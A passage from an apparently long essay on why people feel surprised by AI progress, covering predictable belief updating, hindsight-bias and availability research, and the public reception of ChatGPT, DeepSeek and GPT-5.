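Carlsmith grants that people can often predict which way their beliefs will move. He gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become surer, but she can gain only one percentage point, and the small chance of losing 99 points exactly offsets the likely gain.

Something similar can happen with a danger she thinks is unlikely. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, a woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably harmless can therefore expect to grow slightly more worried as it approaches, but the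 example doesn't justify a jump from 8% to 50%.

A commenter under *Predictable updating about AI risk* says that financial markets have seemed to revise their interest rate forecasts in the same direction again and again, and argues that this can be rational when the thing being forecast has a slow-moving component. A forecaster who can't tell a lasting change from a temporary one may reasonably adjust a little at a time, and her adjustments will look predictable to anyone who knows how things turned out. Carlsmith's rule concerns what she could have predicted at the time, so a series of upward revisions in an old AI forecast is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove that she broke the rule.

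The argument also assumes that the later reaction will be sound. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate today. Carlsmith says that whether to trust a later reaction is a judgement call, and he tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have seen more of it. That is reasonable when a new model reveals something new, such as how well it plans or writes, but less convincing when the person learns nothing and the model merely feels more real. For example, Carlsmith reports that a research paper about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation, although he would already have thought it very likely that he would see something like it.

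Finally, people may not have the kind of probabilities the rule requires. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the chance that the next American president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, this revision is extremely improbable, but she has only made up two numbers. Many survey answers about AI are probably made up in the same way, though they are less extreme. Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to justify keeping an old estimate. If the estimate was wrong, he thinks it should be corrected at once, even if the change makes the person's earlier beliefs look incoherent.

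The argument is most useful when a person can name an event that would change her estimate, trusts that reaction, and can roughly estimate the event's probability. Suppose a researcher gives some ability a 3% chance of arriving within five years. She admits that a certain demonstration would raise her estimate to 30%, and she thinks she has an even chance of seeing it in the next year. Her estimate today should then be at least 15%, half of 30%.

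## Correcting for hindsight

If someone stated a probability before an event, we can tell how surprised they had reason to be. But most people who say that ChatGPT astonished them, or that they saw it coming, never stated one. They can only report what they remember expecting, and knowing the outcome changes that memory. Psychologists have studied this effect for about fifty years, and it usually makes the past seem less surprising than it was.

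### Judging a war after hearing who won

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment on hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought in mountains that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to the plains. The students had to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

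One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that stated a different outcome as fact. Students who weren't told an outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British won put it at 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who weren't told an outcome and 38.4% among those falsely told that the Gurkhas won.

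Fischhoff ran the test six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and the cases of two psychotherapy patients, for a total of 24 comparisons. Learning of an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It roughly doubled the odds, and raised them by a larger factor when the outcome had seemed unlikely. Doubling the odds turns a probability of 10% into 18%, so an improbable event looks less improbable but still far from certain.

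Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. This hardly helped, as they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who really didn't know. He asked others to guess the answers of students at other universities who hadn't been told the outcome, and the guesses were 8.7 points too high. People who know an outcome therefore overestimate what others could have foreseen almost as much as what they could have foreseen themselves.

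### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

It can be reasonable to raise a probability after the event. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. You have drawn two of each, putting every ball back, so you give the next ball a 50% chance of being blue. If it is blue, you should suspect that the urn holds more blue balls than red, and that a blue ball was more likely than you thought. In the same way, someone who had given language models little chance could rightly decide after seeing ChatGPT that she had underestimated them, but she would be wrong to conclude that she had expected it all along.

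Fischhoff and Beyth therefore tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. The students didn't know that the researchers would ask about their answers again. Weeks or months later, the researchers asked them to recall their probabilities, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

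After two weeks, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% of students mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had.

The size of the shift is harder to judge. For events that students believed had happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted this line to the typical answers:

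remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

A student who had said 10% would typically remember about 58%, a far bigger change than in the Gurkha experiment. Hindsight probably doesn't account for all of it. Some very low answers must have been slips or passing moods, and a student who reconstructed her answer from scratch would have given a more ordinary one. Students also disagreed about what had happened, and someone who wrongly remembered thinking an event likely may have been more inclined to believe it had occurred.

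The students' remembered forecasts made the outcomes look less surprising than their original forecasts did. Events they had originally called impossible happened 10% of the time, and those they had given a 5% chance happened 16% of the time. But almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

More than 800 scholarly papers had featured hindsight bias by 2012, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012). Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar average effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation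 of .17, which it describes as small and which converts to about 0.35 standard deviations.

An effect of 0.39 means that if one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't are picked at random, the person who knows would give it a higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect is therefore easy to see in averages, but it is a poor way to judge any one person's memory.

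Guilbault and colleagues found larger hindsight effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Advances in AI are real events, and people rarely feel neutral about them, so the average effect for AI may be below 0.39.

Later replications of the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60. The other two, by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, failed. These failures count for less if the studies were small, because a study comparing two groups needs about 100 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect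 of 0.39. Two failures don't outweigh the large successful replication and two meta-analyses, though the averages in meta-analyses can be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

These experiments were about wars, riots, patients and state visits, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. A direct test would be simple. AI Digest, for instance, has 421 people's forecasts for 2025 and could ask those people to recall their predictions before letting them check.

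### What people mean by "I knew it"

"I knew it" can mean three different things. The psychologist Hartmut Blank and others, whose work Roese and Vohs build on, divide hindsight bias into memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. Someone whose *memory* is distorted says "I told you language models would do this" when she told nobody, or said something weaker. Someone who believes in *inevitability* says ChatGPT had to happen, given how much computing power companies were buying. Someone who claims *foreseeability* says she could see it coming.

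These beliefs have partly different causes. After an outcome, facts that fit it come to mind more readily than facts that don't, which mainly distorts memory. A good causal story mainly makes the outcome seem inevitable. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people see many possible causes and effects when looking ahead but fix on one outcome when looking back, and so neglect chance. The story "more computing power produced ChatGPT" is true but doesn't explain why OpenAI released a chatbot in November 2022 instead of waiting a year, or why so many people wanted to use it.

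Whether people call an outcome foreseeable also depends on self-esteem. Roese and Vohs explain that people who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have foreseen it, because this absolves them of blame. Bystanders can flatter themselves by saying they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

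This is a reason to be careful with statements from AI companies. The OpenAI security employee who said the models' new abilities had arrived suddenly was explaining incidents involving the company's own agents. The statement may well be true, but it is also what someone would say to avoid blame. A commentator with no responsibility for the incidents is tempted instead to say that the abilities were foreseeable.

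### Why hindsight cannot explain too much surprise

Suppose a woman gave a chatbot like ChatGPT a 5% chance of appearing by the end of 2022. When one did, her surprise was 4.3 bits. A year later, she remembers having given it a 20% chance, which would have made her surprise only 2.3 bits. Hindsight bias has removed almost half of the surprise from her account.

Hindsight bias usually makes people remember being less surprised than they were, so it cannot explain why they seem more surprised by AI than the forecasts warranted. Correcting for it leaves more surprise to explain. If people still say a year later that they were astonished, and the bias has affected their memories, they were probably more astonished at the time.

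Hindsight bias could also help cause the next surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and now remembers giving it 50%. He resolves to prepare for 50% events in future, which leaves him just as unprepared for the next event he rates at 30%. If he had remembered correctly, he might have learned that the evidence was too thin for confident forecasts. A person who forgets how much GPT-3 surprised her in 2020 may make the same mistake about its successors. Fischhoff and Beyth call this link to future surprises speculation, since their experiment didn't test it.

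### When surprise survives

Some researchers have found people misremembering in the other direction. *I could never have expected it to happen* (Mazursky and Ofir, 1990) reports three experiments in which people who had experienced something unexpected remembered their earlier judgements as further from the outcome than they really were. If that also happens with AI, people will exaggerate how surprised they were.

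Mark and Mellor (1994), in *we don't expect it happened*, objected that the experiments had asked people to rate the quality of products, not the likelihood of events. A product can look worse because a better one came along, which has nothing to do with remembering a forecast. Mazursky and Ofir (1996), in *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?*, replied that people may acknowledge their surprise when an outcome is highly unexpected. Ofir and Mazursky (1997), in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, then reported three more experiments, which found ordinary hindsight bias when surprise was low or moderate and a reversal when it was high. The same two researchers ran both sets of experiments, so the second set is weaker support than an independent replication.

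Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, suggests that the findings can be reconciled if hindsight bias depends on how much surprise is left after someone has tried to make sense of an event. On this account, people look for an explanation when an outcome is unexpected. If they find a good one, the outcome begins to seem obvious, and they show more hindsight bias than usual. If they don't, the bias may shrink or reverse. An expected outcome produces little bias because there is little to explain. Pezzo reports four experiments that support this account.

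Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, compared this account with two rival accounts. One is Fischhoff's "creeping determinism", in which the outcome blends automatically with everything else a person knows. The other is Ofir and Mazursky's view that people infer what they must have thought from how surprised they are. Ash gave 133 students a story about a tennis match or an ancient battle, with equally strong evidence for each side. He asked them to rate who was likely to win, then told them the result. Some students also read arguments that repeated the evidence for one side. A week later, all the students tried to recall their original rating.

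| Read after the result | Bias expected from creeping determinism | Bias expected if surprise is a clue | Bias expected from making sense | Bias found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the winner | Larger | Larger | Smaller | 0.25 |
| Nothing more | Usual | Usual | Usual | 0.25 |
| Evidence for the loser | Smaller | None or reversed | Larger | 0.48 |

Students who read the evidence for the loser found the result more surprising and showed the largest bias, as Pezzo's account implies. But the differences in bias between the groups were not statistically significant, and Ash calculates that his study had only a 17% chance of detecting such a difference. Reading the evidence for the winner did not reduce the bias, which counts slightly against Pezzo's account. Because the stories were evenly balanced, no result can have been a great shock, so the experiment barely tests whether extreme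 surprise reverses the bias.

The reversal is plausible but much less well established than ordinary hindsight bias. If Pezzo is right, how people remember their surprise at ChatGPT should depend on whether they can explain what it does. Researchers who find the smooth improvement of language models with size a satisfying explanation should tend to forget how surprised they were. People who still can't see how a program that predicts text could write an essay should remember their surprise well, or even exaggerate it.

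This makes Bengio's testimony to the Senate harder to interpret. If he had found a good explanation for ChatGPT by 2023, he had probably been even more surprised than he said. If it still puzzled him, he may have remembered being more surprised than he was.

### "I always knew" and "everyone saw it coming"

Hindsight bias makes people overstate others' foresight as well as their own. Fischhoff's students, who knew how an event had turned out, overestimated how likely that outcome had seemed to people who didn't know. A journalist who writes in 2023 that experts had long expected ChatGPT may be making the same mistake in good faith.

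The way people look for old forecasts makes hindsight bias worse. After a milestone arrives, they search for people who predicted it, and among many forecasters somebody nearly always did. Suppose 1,000 commentators each name the year in which a machine will first do some task. Fifty of them understand the subject and have an even chance of naming the right year, and the other 950 pick at random from the next 50 years. About 25 of the knowledgeable commentators will be right, along with about 19 of the guessers. An article that interviews a dozen of these 44 will include about five who were lucky, and will probably not mention the 956 who were wrong.

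A second forecast does much to separate them. If all 44 had also named a year for another task, about 12 of the knowledgeable ones would be right again, but probably none of the lucky ones. (This assumes that the two tasks are unrelated. Someone who guesses that everything will come early could be lucky twice.)

People remembered for predicting a technology often predicted something different from what arrived. The computer scientist David Gelernter is sometimes credited with predicting the World Wide Web in his 1991 book *Mirror Worlds*. The web shared some features with his vision, but Davis (2022), in *What has surprised me in computer technology*, points out that Gelernter imagined something more centralised and technically much more complicated, with more civic life and less shopping and fun. A reader who knows only that he "predicted the web" will think it was more foreseeable than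 it was.

Repeating Alexander's joke about the 352 experts without mentioning the less successful 2022 survey misleads in the same way. The claim that "nobody saw it coming" can be just as selective. It was false of ChatGPT, since some people had expected rapid progress in language models, but a writer who wants a dramatic story has little reason to look for them.

### What Davis's earlier self would have thought

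Davis, a computer scientist, wrote his essay in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Some of his friends had claimed that anyone in 1980 or 1990 who heard what systems like GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 could do would have been flabbergasted and concluded that AI must be close to human-level intelligence. Davis disagreed. He thought his earlier self would have been impressed, but that a fair presentation would have included the systems' strange failures and left him thinking there was a long way to go. He expected that he would have been more surprised by how the systems were built, by learning from vast amounts of data with almost no built-in knowledge, than by what they could do.

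Others suggested that he was jaded and a victim of hindsight. He said this might be partly true, but listed things that had surprised him and still did, including web search, Wikipedia, smartphones and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

The list is a good answer to the charge that he forgets every surprise. Some of the items also rest on more than his own memory. In about 1984 he told his wife that they wouldn't live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix, and she likes to remind him of it. Another item involves the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Until May 2019 he loudly assured everyone he knew that the challenge was safe from programs that learn only from text. Then he got an email announcing that such a program had scored 75%, and he jumped out of his seat.

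But the list can't show that he would have taken GPT-3 calmly. It includes only surprises he remembers, so any that hindsight had made him forget would be missing. The prediction about video might have been missing too if his wife had forgotten it. For GPT-3, he has to imagine what he would have thought in 1990. Fischhoff asked almost exactly the same of the students who had to ignore the outcome, and they were bad at it. He is also thinking back more than thirty years, whereas Fischhoff and Beyth's students already showed a clear bias after two weeks.

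Davis's friends have no better support for their claim. Like him, they were imagining how someone in 1990 would have reacted, and they may have pictured that person seeing only the successes. Davis is right that the reaction would depend on the demonstration. Someone who saw ten good answers from GPT-3 could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion than someone who also saw ten absurd ones.

Davis also makes a point that doesn't depend much on memory. He was hugely surprised when learning from data won out over hand-written rules, which he dates to the 1990s, and most individual successes after that didn't seem like huge further surprises. Someone who has accepted an unlikely general change should give its consequences a higher probability, so each one should surprise them less. Davis could therefore have been calm about GPT-3 in 2020 without hindsight, though it doesn't follow that he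 would have been calm about it in 1980, before that change.

Davis only partly fits Pezzo's account. He still finds the success of learning from data extremely counterintuitive, so it makes sense that he remembers it as a surprise. But web search engines also still amaze him, even though he has taught a graduate course on them seven times and must be able to explain them very well.

### Remedies

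The simplest remedy is a dated record of forecasts, like the survey answers that AI Impacts keeps. People need to look up what they predicted, because making a forecast is not enough to prevent hindsight bias. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study, students who had made forecasts before Nixon's trips and later tried to remember them showed about as much bias as students who had made none and had to guess what they would have said.

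A record of a forecast corrects a distorted memory, but it doesn't stop the forecaster from thinking that the outcome was inevitable or that she should have foreseen it. She may read her old forecast of 10% and wonder how she missed signs that now seem obvious. Writing down the reasons as well as the number helps, because knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important. A forecaster who reads in 2023 that she doubted language models because they were bad at arithmetic can check whether that was a sensible reason at the time.

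Listing every forecast on a question, including those that were wrong or said that nothing would happen, corrects for the tendency to remember only the successful forecasters. The case for this is mostly arithmetic, as with the 1,000 commentators, but Fischhoff and Beyth's results illustrate it too. Their students had been badly wrong about unlikely events. The researchers could see this only by sorting about 1,900 forecasts by probability and counting how many of the events in each group had happened, because a few memorable predictions would not have revealed it. Where no complete list exists, a reader impressed by one correct forecaster can at least ask how many people made forecasts.

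Expertise may not protect people from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but one from 2004, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias. AI researchers' memories of what they expected therefore need checking as much as anyone's.

Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently, which they call consistently effective. In one study, physicians who knew a patient's diagnosis judged how likely it had seemed. Those who first had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Guilbault and colleagues, however, reviewed 95 studies and found that those that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than the others. In Ash's experiment, reminders of why the other side could have won did not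 reduce the bias and may have increased it.

Part of the disagreement may come from how hard it feels to list reasons for the alternative outcome. Ash describes an experiment in which listing two reasons made no significant difference to hindsight bias, while listing ten made it worse. People who struggle to think of a tenth reason may conclude that the alternative was never likely, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

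The kind of alternative people imagine also matters. They warn that a thought such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won" can strengthen hindsight bias, because it neatly explains the defeat. It is safer to imagine that chance timing had gone differently. For example, Google's Minerva paper appeared just before the deadline in Steinhardt's contest. If it had come out two days later, nobody would now say that the forecasters had missed the obvious.

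## Testing whether availability explains it

Availability, unlike hindsight bias, might explain why anyone was more surprised by ChatGPT than the forecasts justified. People who judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind may underestimate its chances, even if they have heard a forecast that puts them higher.

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea in *Availability* (1973). In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, like "ask", and people apparently took this ease as a sign that words starting with K are more common. FORRT's *Availability* lists a successful replication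 with about 2,900 participants.

The shortcut often works, because common things tend to be easy to recall. But nobody can recall past cases of something that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to think of a story leading from the present to the event, and call the event unlikely if no good story comes to mind. They cited a 1962 study of flood plain managers, who seemed unable to imagine floods unlike those they had lived through and took the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they should worry about. Tversky and Kahneman offered this part of their account as speculation, since their own experiments were about countable frequencies.

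### What happens when people picture an event

Later experiments tested the speculation more directly. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its record were no different. Asking some students to explain the event they had imagined also made no difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

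In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues looked at events that are hard to picture. They told students about an invented disease with either familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, or obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about it, while those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to.

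The letter experiment is solid, but psychologists now dispute whether the feeling of ease drives such judgements. In a well-known 1991 experiment, people listed either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who had to list many rated themselves as less assertive, supposedly because they had struggled to think of enough. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* reports a failed attempt to repeat this with 661 people. Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled many studies of this kind in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, but Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that they did not fully correct for unpublished failures, and that these could account for all 200 significant results.

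Carroll and Sherman and colleagues used a different method, so these failures don't refute them. They do make it risky to lean on the finding about obscure symptoms, which depends most on the feeling of difficulty. (They also cast doubt on the advice to stop at two or three reasons when correcting for hindsight, since that advice assumes that struggling to list ten will backfire.)

### Film robots and benchmark scores

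If availability affects how people judge AI, they should expect too much of abilities that films and the news have made vivid, such as a robot's walking and talking. They should expect too little of abilities they know only as numbers, such as the mathematical skill measured by the MATH benchmark, where scores jumped in 2022.

Fiction is also the best argument against this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman remark that a film about an accidental nuclear war can temporarily make one seem more likely. By the same reasoning, decades of talking computers on screen should have made people expect ChatGPT too early and feel bored when it arrived. Some poll results fit this, including the short timelines that Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave in 2018.

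Tversky and Kahneman's paper also suggests an answer. They thought that once people have a compelling scenario in mind, they find it harder to think of others. The computer HAL has a voice and a will of its own, and runs a spaceship. Someone who thinks of HAL on hearing "artificial intelligence" may readily believe that human-level AI is coming, yet never consider a chatbot that writes cover letters and makes up book references.

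The answer is plausible, but it makes availability too flexible an explanation, because fiction can account both for people who expected AI too early and for people who expected it too late. Researchers can test the explanation only if someone specifies in advance which abilities are easy to picture.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers comes close to such a test. A few months earlier, millions of people had watched AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the survey, researchers expected too much of game-playing programs and robots, and too little of programs that work with language and code. Availability would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary extrapolation from the fields that had recently advanced fastest.

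### ChatGPT: what was there before the chat page

OpenAI first made GPT-3 available in 2020. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications used it, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* describes a model that could write emails, articles, poetry and code in a dozen programming languages. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), a year before it released ChatGPT.

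People didn't have to know how to program, because an account came with a "playground", a web page where they could type some text and press "Execute". But few people seem to have known this. *How to use the GPT-3 language model* describes a poll Willison ran in 2022, in which the most common answer by far was "No, I don't know how to". He explained that they could try it free if they had an email address and a phone number and were in a supported country. He thought OpenAI had put people off by marketing the product as an API, a tool for programmers. People who answer a programmer's poll are probably more technical than most, so the general public must have known even less.

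An improved version of GPT-3 was running in the playground until just before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's *Outage for text-davinci-002* (2022) records that this version went down for 57 minutes on 17 November, 13 days before ChatGPT's release. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's commercial product had not gained much traction by then.

On 30 November, OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web as a free chat page. A million users signed up in five days, according to Willison (2025), and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million in January. Even if "tens of thousands" of developers meant 90,000, ChatGPT had over a thousand times as many users within about two months. Many people besides those developers had no doubt read text by GPT-3 in one of the 300 applications, perhaps without knowing it.

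The model had changed too, though less than its reception suggests. In an interview published in March 2023, Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. OpenAI had trained this one to hold a conversation and be more helpful, which matters a lot to someone who has never written a prompt. But if Leike is right, some of the milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT may have been achievable with a model that researchers could already have tried when they answered the 2022 survey.

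### What ChatGPT's makers said

OpenAI's staff were also surprised, but by the public's response to ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had announced it as "an early demo". Willison quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying that nobody there had been "that enamored by it", and Forbes reported that the company had shelved it a few months earlier to work on more specialised products. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* reports that Brockman admitted he hadn't known whether it would work, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, called the response "definitely surprising". John Schulman, who also worked on ChatGPT, had expected it to gain a following but not to become anywhere near as popular as a mainstream product.

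Their colleague Sandhini Agarwal offered the explanation that the staff work on these models so much they forget how surprising the models can be to outsiders.

All these remarks date from after ChatGPT's success. Like Bengio's testimony, they are more credible because they run against hindsight bias, but the speakers may have exaggerated, since modesty about a huge success makes a good story.

Most early users of ChatGPT had neither seen a forecast nor tried an earlier model, so we can't tell from their reaction which of the two they needed. OpenAI's staff had used the models daily and were not astonished by what ChatGPT could do. This suggests that using earlier models prevents much of the surprise, though the staff may also have had better forecasts than anyone else.

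Direct experience with AI does not always prevent surprise, however. Planned Obsolescence reports conversations with many researchers who had seen what the free version of ChatGPT could do but were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning a few months later. Their experience with the current model had not given them a good forecast for the next one. Like the flood managers, they may have judged what was possible by the most extreme case they had seen.

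### DeepSeek in January 2025

Investors had much better access to the evidence about DeepSeek than the public had to GPT-3. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a language model called V3 on 26 December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stock markets barely reacted. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, which anyone could use for free in the company's chat app. A week later, it was the top free app in Apple's American store. That day Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

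Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, responded within days in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3 had been the real innovation, that people should have noticed it a month earlier, and that even V3 lay close to the expected trend. By his guess, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. V3 arrived up to a year after Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he judged V3 to be worse by an amount worth another factor of two. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost eight times less:

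8 × $5.6 million ≈ $45 million

Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek-V3's training cost was roughly in line with the trend.

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend limits on chip sales to China. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the case for V3 being behind relied heavily on unpublished internal tests, and he doubted the factor of two. Without that factor, V3 would be on the trend only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost about $22 million or less, and Amodei gave no exact figure.

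Amodei also published his factor of four after the event, when hindsight could have influenced it. But researchers at Epoch AI had estimated in March 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. So investors could have found a forecast if they wanted one, and the V3 report had been public for a month. But until late January they had lacked a product that they and everyone they knew could try. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI's equivalent, o1, mostly hid.

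This looks like a case of availability, but R1's release also gave investors new information. R1 came close to o1 only about four months after OpenAI previewed that model. The company that achieved the expected saving was also Chinese, which Amodei himself called the new element, and investors could have expected costs to fall without knowing who would cut them. The fall in share prices also does not show that most investors were surprised. Some will have sold because they expected others to sell, and Nvidia regained almost 9% the next day.

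### People who know only older or weaker models

If contact matters, a new model should surprise people more the further it is from the last one they used. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 helps test this because experts and ordinary users had been using very different models. Wildeford's essay *GPT-5* calls the model an incremental step on benchmarks and a "meh" for experts, but the essay's subtitle calls it "a giant leap for normal people".

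Altman gave figures that month that help explain this. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day, and afterwards 7% did. Among subscribers to the cheapest paid plan, the share rose from 7% to 24%. Free users had had some access to reasoning models since January 2025, but they had to select one themselves, and hardly any did. GPT-5 came with a system that could select one automatically.

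So in the summer of 2025, most people who said they had tried AI and knew what it could do were probably talking about models well behind the best ones. The figures are only indirect evidence, though, because someone who doesn't use a reasoning model on a given day may have used one the week before, and the figures don't show what people believe. To connect use with belief, a survey would have to ask people which model they last used and what they think the best one can do.

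### Growth that people underestimate

A person can know the current state of AI and the recent trend and still expect too little progress if she is bad at imagining rapid growth. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to work out the first few steps and extrapolate, which produces estimates that are far too low when each step is larger than the last.

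Wagenaar and Sagaria found the same kind of error with growth over time in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). In one problem, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and people had to estimate its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Telling them about exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

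In 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans similarly underestimated the growth in coronavirus cases. But their participants did better after a short instruction to avoid the error, which contradicts the 1975 result and suggests that people can partly correct the error.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may be another case of this error, since the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and could do half-hour tasks seven months ago. Someone who expects another half-hour every seven months will predict 3.5-hour tasks after 35 months, but five doublings would lead to 32-hour tasks.

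O'Neill and colleagues don't test whether people make this mistake about AI, and existing forecasts suggest that it is at most part of the problem. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel expected the longest task that AI could reliably complete to go from 1.5 hours to three during the rest of 2026. Linear growth at that rate would reach eight hours early in 2029, but the panel's median date for eight hours was 2037, and failing to account for compound growth can't explain the extra eight years.

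Forecasters with more expertise also made a different error. In the 2022 tournament, both groups chose too low a growth rate for spending on AI training, so compounding it correctly wouldn't have fixed their forecasts. Exponential growth bias also doesn't apply easily to benchmark scores, which can't double for long before they reach 100%.

### Events that seem far away

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. In an experiment they published in 1998, people who imagined doing an activity next year tended to describe its purpose, while those who imagined doing it tomorrow described its mechanics. The first group might describe reading a science fiction book as "broadening my horizons", and the second as "flipping pages". In a later study with Michael Sagristano, people sorted the things they would need for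 an event such as a camping trip into fewer, broader groups if the event was months away.

On this theory, a person could agree in 2016 that machines would probably write history essays by 2023 while picturing almost nothing. The actual essays would have details she hadn't pictured, such as the oddly even tone of a pupil's homework or a quotation from a historian who never existed. These details might startle her even if she hadn't been wrong about the probability. The theory could therefore explain why someone with a sound forecast still feels surprised, which exponential growth bias cannot do.

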